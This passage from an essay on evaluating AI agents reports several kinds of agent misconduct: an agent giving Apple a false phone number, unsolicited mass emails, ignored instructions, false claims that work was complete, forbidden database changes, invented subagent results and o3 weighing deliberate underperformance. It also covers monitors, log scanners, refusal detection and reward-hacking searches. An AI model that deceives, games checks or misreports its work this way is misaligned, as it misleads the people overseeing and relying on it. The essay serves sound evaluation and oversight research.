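That monitor would still miss one harmful action in five. Requiring a person's approval is safer for steps that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or making a payment. The approval has to come before the first contact with an outsider. CRUX's team had to approve the app's public release, but by then Apple had received the false phone number.

Evaluators lose little evidence by requiring approval. If an agent writes a dishonest email and tries to send it, the log records the attempt even if the approver blocks the email. Evaluators then cannot see how the agent would handle a reply, though they could recover some of this evidence by using recipients who have agreed to take part. The approver should answer only yes or no, since explaining what is wrong with the email would help the agent write a better one.

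A technical barrier is more dependable than an instruction. After the mass emails and similar incidents, AI Village's staff told the agents not to send unsolicited messages. That was sensible, but agents don't always obey such instructions, as Codex's persistent shortcuts in Papailiopoulos's experiment showed. AI Village's agents sent email through the ordinary Gmail interface. An account that instead held every message until a person released it would work even if an agent forgot or ignored the rule.

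### Stopping rules

Before the run, evaluators should write down what will make them pause or end it. Some rules protect outsiders. Evaluators might, for example, pause the run whenever an agent contacts someone without approval, gives false information to a real organisation or exposes a password. In one of CRUX's research runs, the agent saved an access token, which works much like a password, in its code repository. Such a rule would have required the team to pause the run and replace the token.

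Other rules set the limits on time and money and determine whether evaluators may extend them. CRUX could have announced in advance that any agent finishing early with a rejected draft would get one more day. The extension would then have been part of the task, and readers would not have had to wonder whether the team would have offered it after a better result.

If evaluators end a run to protect outsiders, they should report it as stopped, not as a failure. The agent might otherwise have finished the task, and counting the run as a failure would make a dangerous agent look merely incapable.

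## Having experts grade open-ended work

Evaluators can grade a compiler by running tests and an app by checking whether Apple published it, but they have no such check for a research paper. If the question is new, there is no known answer to compare the paper with, and a paper with working code and tidy tables can still establish nothing. Someone has to judge whether the agent chose a sensible approach and whether its evidence supports its conclusion.

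An agent's own account is a poor guide to whether its work succeeded. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a study of ten models running in Claude Code, in which 641 of 849 failed runs (75.5%) ended with a message that the work was complete. Evaluators therefore need an outside assessment, and have tried automatic scoring, blind peer review and, most recently, shadow evaluation.

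### Automatic scoring

The cheapest method is to replace the open question with a measurable target, as benchmarks do, such as training a small model to a given accuracy in less time. But this removes much of the difficulty of research, because the evaluator has already decided what to study and what counts as success. It doesn't test whether an agent can choose a good hypothesis or recognise that it should start again.

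Evaluators can keep questions open-ended by having a language model grade the answers. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested such a judge on simulated customer service for airlines and shops, where the benchmark has an answer key. The judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. In 11 episodes the agent made a forbidden change to the database, and the judge passed at least 10 of them. A simple rule caught all 11 by checking whether a change was due against whether the agent had made one.

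A consistent judge is therefore not necessarily accurate. Im could measure the judge's errors only because there was an answer key. A new research question has no answer key, so the judge can only be compared with people who know the subject.

### Blind peer review

Conference reviewers judge open-ended work every year without knowing who wrote it, so they can't penalize a paper for coming from an AI system. In 2025 a system called AI Scientist-v2 wrote a paper that scored above the acceptance threshold of a workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The company Intology reported that ACL, a leading conference on language research, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, with people helping to prepare the manuscript.

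But a single acceptance depends heavily on luck. NeurIPS measured this in 2014 and 2021 by giving the same papers to two separate committees. By Kirgis and colleagues' summary, about half of the variation in review scores was subjective, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions. A different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

These figures fit together. Suppose that each committee accepts a share *a* of the papers and rejects half of those that the other accepted. The committees then disagree on

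2 × *a* × ½ = *a*

of all papers, so disagreement on a quarter of papers implies an acceptance rate of about a quarter. If both committees had drawn lots at that rate, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of papers. Peer review is better than a lottery, but one acceptance is weak evidence about the quality of one paper.

Conditions have probably worsened since then. Submissions have grown so fast that conferences use software to match papers to reviewers, and many reviewers are inexperienced or work on other topics. NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. A reviewer with a few hours to spare may not notice that an AI-written result is wrong or already known.

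Undisclosed rejections add to the problem. Generating a paper takes little effort, so a developer can submit many, announce the acceptances and say nothing about the rest. A system whose papers each have a 10% chance of acceptance would average two acceptances from twenty submissions, and a reader who heard only about those two would greatly overestimate the system's ability.

The developers of AI Scientist-v2 disclosed that they submitted three papers and that only one passed. But Fujimura points out that they had first selected the most promising output to submit, so even one in three probably overstates how often the system's papers would pass. Fujimura instead reported all of five consecutive runs, and AI reviewers judged the resulting papers to be at or near workshop level. The paper discloses a small flaw in this record. Fujimura decided to count the pilot run as one of the five after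 seeing three of the later results.

### How a shadow evaluation works

CRUX's research experiment avoids both narrow targets and hurried reviewers. Evaluators find researchers who have written a good paper but not yet made it public. They give an agent the paper's central question, without the paper or its findings, and the researchers grade its work as they would a conference submission.

The paper has to be unpublished to prevent contamination. The original authors make good graders because they have spent months on the question and know which approaches fail and which earlier papers an agent might be repeating. The arrangement also resembles the future that many forecasts of rapid AI progress assume, in which researchers hand whole projects to agents and judge whether the results are useful.

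Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The papers' authors wrote the research question for the agent, without hinting at promising approaches, and advised on how much computing it would need. When the agent had finished, they graded its paper on a NeurIPS review form.

Each question went to a separate agent running Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in API credit and web access, and could have its drafts reviewed by a subagent that saw only the finished PDF and by three outside AI reviewing tools.

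### The two research questions

CRUX's Personas question is about language models' stable habits of style and behaviour. Developers can change these habits with a prompt, which is unreliable, or by retraining the model, which is expensive. The agent had to find out whether a persona can be split into separate traits that researchers can measure and adjust by changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. It also had to show whether the traits could be combined and test whether changing them affected some behaviour it hadn't trained directly.

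The other question concerns TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. It learns from labelled examples at the moment of use, with no further training. If new patients differ from those in the examples, its predictions may get worse without warning. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy had dropped, but not when the data had changed without affecting accuracy. The alarm had to work without the right answers for the new patients and make use of something specific to this kind of model.

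### The grades

Both papers failed clearly. David Africa reviewed the Personas paper and Viet Nguyen the TabPFN paper, each as lead author for their group.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (1–4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (1–4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (1–4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (1–4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (1–6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (1–5) | 4 | 5 |

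Africa mainly complained that the choices behind the Personas experiments seemed arbitrary. The agent had picked five traits, including formality and cheerfulness, without a principled reason, and its results didn't hold when it expanded the list to ten. It measured each trait mainly by counting words typical of that trait. Since it had also trained the model on text full of those words, a higher count might show only that the model had picked up the vocabulary. The paper also conceded that, in a fair comparison, its new method of changing weights worked no better than an existing method that adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs, so Africa was unsure what the new method was for.

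On TabPFN, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent then proposed an alarm that used only the model's outputs, but Nguyen thought it was almost the same as published methods. The alarm's score also fell from 0.76 on data with artificial changes to 0.60 on data with real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

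Both reviewers found the papers very hard to read. The Personas paper had no charts in its main text and cited 16 works, while the original had 15 figures and cited 52 works.

The agents did the engineering well. They used hundreds of GPU hours without trouble and wrote a script that reproduced their results. They also produced a few findings that interested the reviewers. The Personas agent, for instance, found that a model trained on the style of a misbehaving AI could adopt that style without misbehaving. Africa had expected the model to misbehave too, based on earlier work on such training. Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper for being open about its limitations.

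### Five failure modes

From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring causes of failure.

One problem was poor judgement about how much evidence a publishable paper needs. The Personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring and to compare three methods. It tried the first, saw some basic positive results and ignored the other two, so its exploration ended after five hours.

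The agents also responded to criticism without creativity. The TabPFN agent revised its paper through ten rounds of AI review, and every round ended in a "weak reject". The AI reviewers raised many of the problems that Nguyen later raised, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agent treated all the criticisms as similarly important. It narrowed its claims and added caveats where the paper needed a better experiment. Both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

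A third weakness was ineffective backtracking. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of looking for a seventh, it decided to write a paper arguing that the task was impossible. It had given up individual ideas after weak tests, but it wouldn't give up the paper it had built on those failures, which fits the complaint that agents stuck to unpromising work. The instructions may have contributed, since they required a paper and didn't let the agent report that it had nothing worth publishing.

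The agents were also bad at managing resources. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the two agents spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000, although they could check their spending at any time and their instructions encouraged them to use what was left. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models underestimate how much an agent can do in an hour because they learn from human writing how long work takes.

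Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. CRUX had set a nine-page limit, and both papers ran onto a tenth page. NeurIPS would have rejected them for that alone, without sending them to reviewers. One agent also never used the credit CRUX had given it for a $60 review from the best outside tool.

The five failure modes overlap. The Personas agent's decision to stop exploring after five hours could count as poor judgement, poor use of time or a forgotten instruction, since CRUX had asked for a minimum period of exploration. The categories are therefore better read as a description of how the runs went wrong than as five separate pieces of evidence. CRUX's members also disagree about the underlying cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, and others think the agents became locked into early beliefs.

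### Were the graders fair?

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, which could have made them harsher. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were so poor that any such bias hardly matters. Several of the faults don't depend on a grader's attitude to AI. Anyone can check a paper's length, and testing a handful of signals does not show that every possible signal fails.

The AI reviews also somewhat support the rejections. The reviewing subagent was given only the PDF and had no competing paper, yet it too objected to the hand-picked traits and the sweeping conclusion about TabPFN. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. But it was usually slightly more lenient than the human reviewers, and nobody knows whether it would have accepted a good paper, because it was never given one. The rejections therefore look justified, but the exact grades are less certain, since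 prejudice could plausibly account for the difference between a 2 and a 3.

A grader may also prefer the approach they took themselves. The Personas review shows a trace of this. Africa remarked that the agent's paper misses the point of the original, but added that this aside would not belong in a real review. Africa was clearly comparing the two papers, though the review's other criticisms would apply whatever the original paper had done.

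The TabPFN review is better evidence of fairness. Nguyen agreed with the agent that the signals it had tried don't work, and objected only to its conclusion that no signal would. A grader who just wanted the agent to reach the same answer would probably have conceded less.

Other evaluators explicitly grade for similarity to human work. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) scores AI systems on how closely their output matches what the human researchers behind ICLR papers did at the same stage. This makes grading easier, but a system that found a better approach would lose marks for it. Graders in a shadow evaluation can reward a different approach.

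The small sample is a more serious limitation. Suppose that 30% of an agent's papers deserved acceptance and that the graders always judged correctly. The chance of two rejections in two attempts would still be

0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

The number of rejections alone therefore can't rule out an agent that succeeds fairly often. But the reviews also show that neither paper came close to acceptance and that both failed for similar reasons, which makes it unlikely that Opus 4.8, in this scaffold, often wrote good papers on questions like these. However, the two questions may have been unusually hard.

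The experiment also lacks a human comparison. The original papers were submissions that NeurIPS had not yet accepted, and nobody graded them on the same form. NeurIPS accepts only a quarter of submissions, and although the originals may well have been excellent, the experiment doesn't measure how far the agents' papers fell below them.

### Blind graders and a second opinion

Each of the agents' papers received one human review. Since about half of the variation in NeurIPS scores was subjective, a single grade is noisy even from an expert. The form treats 4 as a borderline accept. If graders' scores vary around a paper's true score with a standard deviation of 1 point, a paper with a true score of 4 would get a 2 or lower only about once in 40 reviews, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the rejections. A second grader would matter much more for a paper that scored 3. Averaging two independent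 scores would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.7.

Averaging two graders' scores doesn't remove a bias they share. A second author of the original paper would also know that an AI had written the new one, and would probably favour the same approach as the first. A specialist from outside the project would add more. CRUX has said it would like "adversarial collaborators" in its core team, and someone who knew the subject and expected the agents to succeed would be a particularly useful grader.

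The original authors know their question went to an agent, so they can't grade blind, but an outside specialist could. Evaluators could remove the names from the agent's paper and the original and ask the specialist to grade both, without saying that either came from an AI. This would also supply the missing human comparison. If the original got a 5 and the agent's paper a 2, prejudice against AI would be a much weaker explanation for the gap. The specialist might still recognise an AI's prose, so evaluators should ask afterwards which paper the specialist thought an AI had written, and why. Evaluators would also need the specialist to promise confidentiality, and the grading would take this second expert several days.

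A cheaper safeguard is to write down the criteria before anyone sees the agent's work. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories. The scientists proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a successful one would have to meet. Claude Opus 5 turned these conditions into detailed marking schemes, the scientists corrected the schemes, and GPT-6 Astra marked the work.

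Lee and colleagues then compared the automatic marking with the scientists' own opinions. Each author read three AI-written papers in random order, without knowing which model had written which. Together they made 41 criticisms about whether the papers had achieved the goal, and the marking matched all of them. For major weaknesses that a journal reviewer would raise, it matched about 80% of the criticisms that the scheme covered. Agreement on scientific quality and impact was only about 69%.

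One disagreement shows why the automatic marking did worse on quality. GPT-6 Astra gave a paper credit for engaging with earlier research because the paper compared its method with several others. The scientist complained that the paper only summarised those methods and didn't explain how they had motivated the new one. A marking scheme is enough to check that a paper makes a comparison, but judging whether the comparison supports the argument still takes an expert.

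This check has the same weakness as CRUX's AI reviews. The scientists were criticising papers that had all fallen short, so the agreement shows that the marking can detect failure, but it is still unknown whether it would detect a good paper.

### Evidence since July 2026

CRUX planned follow-ups that were to include Claude Opus 5, but they seem not to have appeared by early December. Its finding is therefore still based on models from mid-2026, and nobody seems to have published a shadow evaluation of the stronger models released since.

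The closest later test is *Into the Unknown*, published in October. Nine agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups, with no time limit. None of the 135 papers met every condition. The table compares the two models that CRUX used with newer ones from the same companies. "Integrity" includes whether the numbers in a paper match the logs, and "task" covers the required files and the scientist's standard of success.

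| Model | Integrity conditions met | Task conditions met | Papers that met every integrity condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 60% | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 75% | 6 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 80% | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 84% | 11 of 15 |

The newer models are clearly better, and Claude's honesty improved greatly between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5. The overall result of zero understates the agents' scientific ability, because one missing file was enough to fail a paper. Required files or records were inadequate in 128 of the 135 papers, while 83 missed the scientific targets. The first-place result also calls for caution, because GPT-6 Astra graded its own papers as well as the other models'. The scientists checked papers by Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so their check can't show whether Astra graded its own papers too leniently.

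The results of these tasks are hard to compare directly with CRUX's because the agents received a specific direction and a full list of the conditions for success, which left them less to decide. They still failed in similar ways. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts and found that agents had accepted inadequate checks of their own work in 58. In 34, agents had noticed that they were not meeting a requirement and carried on anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, acknowledged that its method had missed its targets on all three materials it was meant to transfer to, but wrote the paper instead of returning to the method. This supports CRUX's finding about backtracking with evidence from a different team and different sciences.

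The two studies' findings on honesty seem to conflict. CRUX found no significant reward hacking by Opus 4.8, but all 15 of that model's papers in *Into the Unknown* failed the integrity check. This is probably partly because the teams applied different standards. CRUX looked for attempts to deceive, while a paper could fail the integrity check over a single mismatch with its code. CRUX had also told its main agent to double-check its subagents' work, and the agent caught five false or invented results by doing so.

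*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) provides stronger evidence against blaming the models alone. Du and Chung tested Station, a scaffold in which six agents, two of them running Opus 4.8, pursue separate ideas and read one another's results. They gave the agents the questions behind three published ICLR papers, turned off web access and counted how many of the original findings the agents rediscovered. Station recovered 62.7% on average, while OpenAI's Codex, running several agents, recovered 15.4%.

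Station has two features that address a problem CRUX observed, which is that agents dropped their best ideas too early. A supervising agent makes the others commit to a research direction for a minimum period, and all the agents must periodically reconsider whether a human researcher would find their work worthwhile. When Du and Chung removed both features, recovery on one task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. A scaffold designed for research might therefore have prevented the problem in CRUX.

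The models may have seen the published papers in training, which can't happen in a shadow evaluation. Memory doesn't easily explain Station's lead, though, because other scaffolds running some of the same models recovered less than 20% on the same task. A more important difference is that Station's score counts matching findings and doesn't show that an expert would accept the report as a paper. Du and Chung say the agents spent considerable effort on directions that human researchers would find uninteresting.

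*ScientistTwo* (2026) makes the boldest claim, reporting that its system writes papers good enough for leading AI conferences, though not yet good enough to be selected as spotlights. The comparison with accepted papers appears to rest on scores from an AI reviewing tool. One such tool also recommended accepting early drafts of papers by CRUX's agents, and the experts later rejected those papers. ScientistTwo may be much better than those agents, and a shadow evaluation would be a good way to find out.

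## Reading the logs

An expert can explain what is wrong with an agent's paper by reading it, but someone has to read the log to find out how the agent came to write it that way. Reading logs is slow and readers miss things, so evaluators need a procedure for it and an estimate of how much they have missed.

### What a log contains

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* divides a log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts, including the task instructions and the scaffold's settings. The execution is the loop of reasoning, actions, results and error messages. The outputs are the final submission and its grading. Most logs also record times, costs and error codes.

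Evaluators can overlook some of what the agent sees. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will carry out harmful requests. Researchers noticed only later that its error messages displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was in an evaluation.

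Kapoor and colleagues say that the log of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Much of this is repetition. The scaffold sends the model its accumulated context at every step, and a complete log stores that context each time. Suppose an agent adds 1,000 tokens per step and works for 500 steps before the scaffold condenses its context. It has produced 500,000 tokens of new text, but the stored inputs come to

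1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 500) ≈ 125 million tokens.

*MemTrace* (2026) describes a similar effect in software that gives models long-term memory. The software's logs exceed a million tokens, partly because each update records the context before and after the change.

Readers can start with a version of the log that leaves out the repetition, but some questions require the full inputs. For example, when an agent ignores a page limit, only the full input shows whether the limit was still in its context. Even the shorter version takes time to read. At 250 words a minute, or about 20,000 tokens an hour, 500,000 tokens would take 25 hours.

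### What the outcome leaves out

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* includes a case study of τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline customers. By reading the logs, the researchers found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as a reference answer that contradicted the airline's policy. On average across 13 models, agents succeeded in all five attempts on 20.8% of the tasks. Removing the flawed tasks raised this average to 40.0%.

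These figures imply that agents almost never succeeded consistently on the flawed tasks, since 20.8% of 50 tasks is 10.4 and 40.0% of 25 is 10. That is partly because the researchers began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, a method that works well for finding errors that lower scores but is likely to miss errors that raise them. They checked each flawed task by hand, so the errors are real, but there may be others that helped the agents.

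The logs also showed differences between models with similar scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash looked about equally reliable, but customers could talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy roughly four times as often.

How an agent succeeds matters because evaluators usually want to predict what it will do elsewhere, and a shortcut may stop working when the website or the scaffold changes. Some people object that only results matter, which is reasonable if the agent will always work under the same conditions. The cause of a failure matters too, since an agent that fails because of a typing error is much less worrying than one that fails because it deleted a branch of the project's code.

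### From a question to a checked finding

Dubois and colleagues set out a seven-step procedure. They call any automated search of a log a "scanner", whether it looks for keywords or asks a language model to judge a passage. Their worked example began when agents scored unexpectedly badly on a set of cybersecurity challenges.

| Step | What evaluators do | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | Decide what the analysis is for | Check whether a fault in the evaluation had distorted the scores |
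| 2. Prepare the logs | Put them in a searchable database and remove incomplete runs | 1,247 transcripts from four models |
| 3. Explore | Read some by hand, then search more widely | Some agents called steps "too dangerous" or stopped halfway |
| 4. Refine the question | Choose signs that a reader could recognise | Look for open refusals and for evasion |
| 5. Build a scanner | Write a search rule or instructions for a model | Sort transcripts into no refusal, partial, indirect and critical |
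| 6. Validate it | Compare its answers with human labels | 99% agreement across the four categories |
| 7. Use the results | Count, compare or rerun | Count refusals for each model |

The third step changed the method here, though it is tempting to skip. The researchers first searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". When they read the transcripts, they found clear refusals that contained none of the keywords, so they switched from keyword search to a language model.

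The 99% agreement is limited evidence of the scanner's accuracy. One researcher supplied the labels, because the team considered refusals fairly easy to recognise. During validation, the team noticed agents that gave up and claimed the challenge was unsolvable, so it widened the definition of an indirect refusal. It then tested the revised scanner on the same validation set. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* recommends testing on examples that were not used to write the rules, because a rule adjusted to fit known cases may do worse on new ones.

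Open-world evaluators also have to adapt the procedure, since they usually have one or two very long logs rather than a thousand short ones. They can divide a log into stages and treat each stage as a separate transcript. Good places to start are messages to outsiders, errors, and points where the agent changed its plan. But passages from one run all come from the same agent doing the same task, so a scanner that works on all of them may still fail on the next agent.

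The purpose also determines which mistakes matter most. If evaluators are looking for a rare and dangerous act, such as deleting a database, missing it is much worse than raising a false alarm, which a person can quickly dismiss. If they want to know how often a habit leads to failure, misses and false alarms both distort the answer.

### Automated readers and the people who check them

Language models can read far more logs than people can, but they make some odd mistakes. Dubois and colleagues report that a model reading a log may start doing the task in it instead of judging it. It may also describe events that never happened, overlook something in the middle of a long passage, or favour work by models similar to itself. They recommend giving the model shorter passages and making it cite the lines that support each finding, so that a person can check it.

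Running both a simple rule and a model on the same log helps because they are unlikely to fail in the same places. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) examined detectors that looked for agents reusing faulty numbers. In one log, a rule-based detector parsed "200-142-16" as 200, −142 and −16, so it missed that the agent had reused a faulty 142.

A scanner can also seem better than it is. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) planted faults in correct customer-service runs and asked a language model to find them from only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For four types of fault that didn't change the reply, the model flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. It couldn't have detected these faults, because it saw the same text as in the clean runs, which it flagged just as often. Evaluators should therefore subtract a scanner's flag rate on clean runs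 from its rate on faulty runs before crediting it with finding faults.

Research teams differ in how much people read after a model has analyzed the logs. *SearchAuditor* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to propose likely errors in failed searches that averaged 65,100 tokens each. One person then checked each case and could correct or discard the proposals. *Failure as a Process* (2026) used the same model to draft labels for coding runs, but two people independently reviewed each failed run in full and made the final decisions. Checking only the model's proposals removes false alarms but is less likely to catch errors the model missed. A full review is better if the team has the resources, although two people who start from the same draft may be misled in the same way.

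### The search for reward hacking

In the research experiment, CRUX's nine log readers used AI assistance, and the team says it verified the AI's output. The readers spent a hundred-odd hours, which is only enough time to read about 2 million tokens without a break. If the logs were anywhere near the size Kapoor and colleagues describe, people can have read only a small part of them directly.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, based on the raw model calls and all the code the agents had saved. Instead, the agents tended to start with attractive claims and drop them when the evidence was weak. This surprised the team, since seven of the collaborators surveyed before the runs had expected agents to report results selectively. The people who read the logs therefore don't seem to have simply found what they expected.

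However, the finding depends on a narrow definition. Kirgis and colleagues counted only attempts to hide or misrepresent work in order to support a more impressive conclusion. Some collaborators argued that settling early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking, since it let the agent deliver a paper without solving the problem. The search is good evidence that the agents didn't pass off weak results as strong ones, but it doesn't show that they avoided shortcuts.

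The main agent caught five false or invented results from its subagents, so its checking was useful, but it may have missed others. A false result is easy to spot in a log when the main agent flags it. If the agent had accepted a sixth without flagging it, the readers might have missed it too.

### Estimating what readers missed

A search that finds nothing is better evidence against frequent misconduct than against a single incident. Suppose readers have a 70% chance of noticing any given incident. If there was only one, they would miss it 30% of the time. If there were three, and noticing each was independent of noticing the others, they would miss all three only 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. It is hard to find out whether the true chance of noticing an incident is 70% or 20%.

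When readers do find incidents, evaluators can use capture-recapture, a method biologists developed for counting animals, to estimate how many the readers missed. In *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, Webster and Kemp (2012) trace the method to an 1896 study of fish migrating into a Danish fjord and point out that it works whenever two or more people search for a finite number of things.

Here is an invented example. Two people read the same log separately. One finds 12 incidents and the other finds 10, with 6 in common, so together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16. The second reader found 6 of the first reader's 12, or half. If that reader also found half of all the incidents, then the 10 they found are half of the total, which must be 20. In general, the estimate is

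*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers each reader found and *m* is the number both found. The readers have therefore probably missed about four. With so few incidents the estimate is rough, and a standard formula puts its standard error at about three.

For the calculation to hold, both readers must cover the same material and agree on what counts as an incident. They must work independently, which means saving their lists before they compare notes. Each reader must also be about as likely to notice one incident as another.

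The last assumption is the least realistic, because some incidents are much easier to notice than others. Suppose a log contains 10 obvious incidents and 20 subtle ones, and each reader has a 90% chance of finding each obvious one and a 10% chance of finding each subtle one. On average, each reader will find 9 + 2 = 11 incidents, and 8.1 + 0.2 = 8.3 of these will be the same for both. The estimate will be about 11 × 11 / 8.3 ≈ 15, half the true number. When readers tend to overlook the same incidents, their findings overlap too much and the estimate is too low. The same happens if both start from one model's list of suspicious passages. If one reader concentrates on code and the other on emails, their findings will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high.

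Evaluators can also check a random sample of what the first search rejected. *TensorBound* (2026) did this with reports of software bugs. Two people examined 600 reports that an initial filter had excluded and found 4 that belonged in the study, which implied that the filter had missed about 45 in all. The study kept 264 reports, so it had found roughly 264 / (264 + 45) = 85% of the relevant ones. But an estimate based on four cases is very uncertain, and the number missed could plausibly have been anywhere from 14 to 111.

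CRUX couldn't have learned much about reward hacking from either method. With no incidents, capture-recapture has nothing to compare, and a small sample of passages could easily miss a rare event. It would be better to plant a few invented incidents in a copy of the log and count how many the readers find, with some clean copies to measure false alarms. Kirgis and colleagues didn't report an estimate of missed incidents of any kind. With nine readers, they could have had two read the same stretch of log separately with little extra work. Kapoor and colleagues say that log analysis "can never be considered complete" and suggest releasing logs so that others can look for what the team missed.

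### Why reasoning traces are incomplete

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before it acts. It is useful evidence, but it isn't a recording of the process that produced the action. Patterns in the prompt and habits from training also affect the model's internal calculations, and the trace may not mention them. Researchers have studied this gap since at least 2023, when Turpin and colleagues published a paper on models' unfaithful explanations of their answers.

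In the App Store experiment, Kapoor and colleagues had the agent's recorded reasoning but still couldn't say for sure why it had invented a phone number.

A model may also write down a plan and then not follow it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* describes a case in which OpenAI's o3 considered deliberately doing badly on a test and then answered honestly. A trace like this is a good reason to investigate, because it shows that the model generated the idea. If a trace has no such passage, that is much weaker evidence that the model had no hidden reason. Where possible, evaluators should check the trace against the model's actions. If an agent writes that it has run a test, the log should contain the command and its result.

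### When readers disagree about the cause

Two people can agree on every event in a log and still explain it differently. CRUX's collaborators, for example, disagreed over whether the agents lacked creativity or were locked into their early ideas. Kirgis and colleagues chose the label "creative problem solving" because it described what the task required. They also published the disagreement, so readers can treat the label as one interpretation.

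The readers' expectations may have influenced their choice of failure modes. Before the runs, seven of the twelve people surveyed had picked "creativity & judgment" as the most likely cause of failure, and the final analysis lists both among its five failure modes. Those seven may simply have been right, but Kirgis and colleagues admit that they may have more readily noticed failures that fitted their expectations.

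Disagreement about causes is common even when the stakes are lower. In *MemTrace*, pairs of people asked to identify the cause of a failure disagreed in 3% to 46% of cases, depending on the pair and the system. Evaluators can reduce the problem by having readers record events before causes. For example, two people can check that the agent dropped an idea after one small test before they debate whether to conclude that it lacked creativity. It also helps if some readers don't know what the team expects to find or whether the run succeeded, since someone who knows that a paper was rejected will look for reasons.

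A comparison with successful runs would help more. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* recommends first checking whether a behaviour is more common in failures than in successes. CRUX had no successful research runs, so its logs can't be used to check whether agents that write good papers also abandon ideas quickly. Its failure modes are plausible explanations for the rejections, but the logs alone can't establish that they caused them.

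An experiment could separate the two explanations. Evaluators could give new copies of the model the TabPFN question from the point where the agent had rejected its six approaches. Some copies would get the full history and others only a short list of what had failed. If the copies without the history found better approaches, the original agent was probably stuck on its early ideas, and a scaffold that forced a fresh start might help. If neither group did, the model more likely lacked good ideas. CRUX's agents could have started fresh subagents themselves, but they rarely did so for this purpose.

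## Testing whether a result can be trusted

A log shows what an agent did in one run, but not how often it would do the same again. Long runs cost too much to repeat until that is clear, so evaluators have to work out what they can conclude from a few runs, and check whether the setup or their own expectations produced the result.

### One success and three failures

The App Store experiment had one full run, and the agent succeeded. This proves that the task was possible for Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, with the help CRUX gave it, but it is very weak evidence of how often the same agent would succeed.

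Evaluators can't observe *p*, the agent's chance of success on any one attempt, but they can rule out values that would give the observed result less than a 5% chance, the usual cut-off. The chance of one success in one run is *p*, so they can rule out any value below 0.05. The one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate is therefore 5%, which means that an agent that fails 19 times out of 20 could have published the app.

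For failures the calculation runs the other way. The chance of three failures in three independent runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>3</sup>. The highest value of *p* that evaluators can't rule out is the one that makes this equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>3</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/3</sup> ≈ 0.63.

Three failures in a row are thus compatible with an agent that succeeds almost two times in three.

| Result | Bound on the success rate (one-sided, 95%) |
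|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 run | At least 5% |
| 3 successes in 3 runs | At least 37% |
| 2 failures in 2 runs | At most 78% |
| 3 failures in 3 runs | At most 63% |
| 29 failures in 29 runs | At most 10% |

One successful run shows that an agent can do a task, but it takes 29 straight failures to show that the agent succeeds at most about one time in ten. At the research experiment's API budget of $3,000 a run, 29 runs could cost $87,000.

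Even a weak agent is likely to succeed at least once if it makes enough attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is given by the pass@*k* formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. For *p* = 0.1 and ten attempts, that chance is 65%. An evaluator who made ten attempts and described only the successful one could produce a write-up much like CRUX's. Kapoor and colleagues reported one main run and two rehearsals that stopped before submission, so readers know that the main run wasn't a lucky one picked from ten.

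### Why repeats of one task count for less

These bounds assume that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. Repeated runs on the same question violate this assumption, because an agent that fails a question once will probably fail it again. Runs that share a scaffold can also fail together, since one bug may affect them all.

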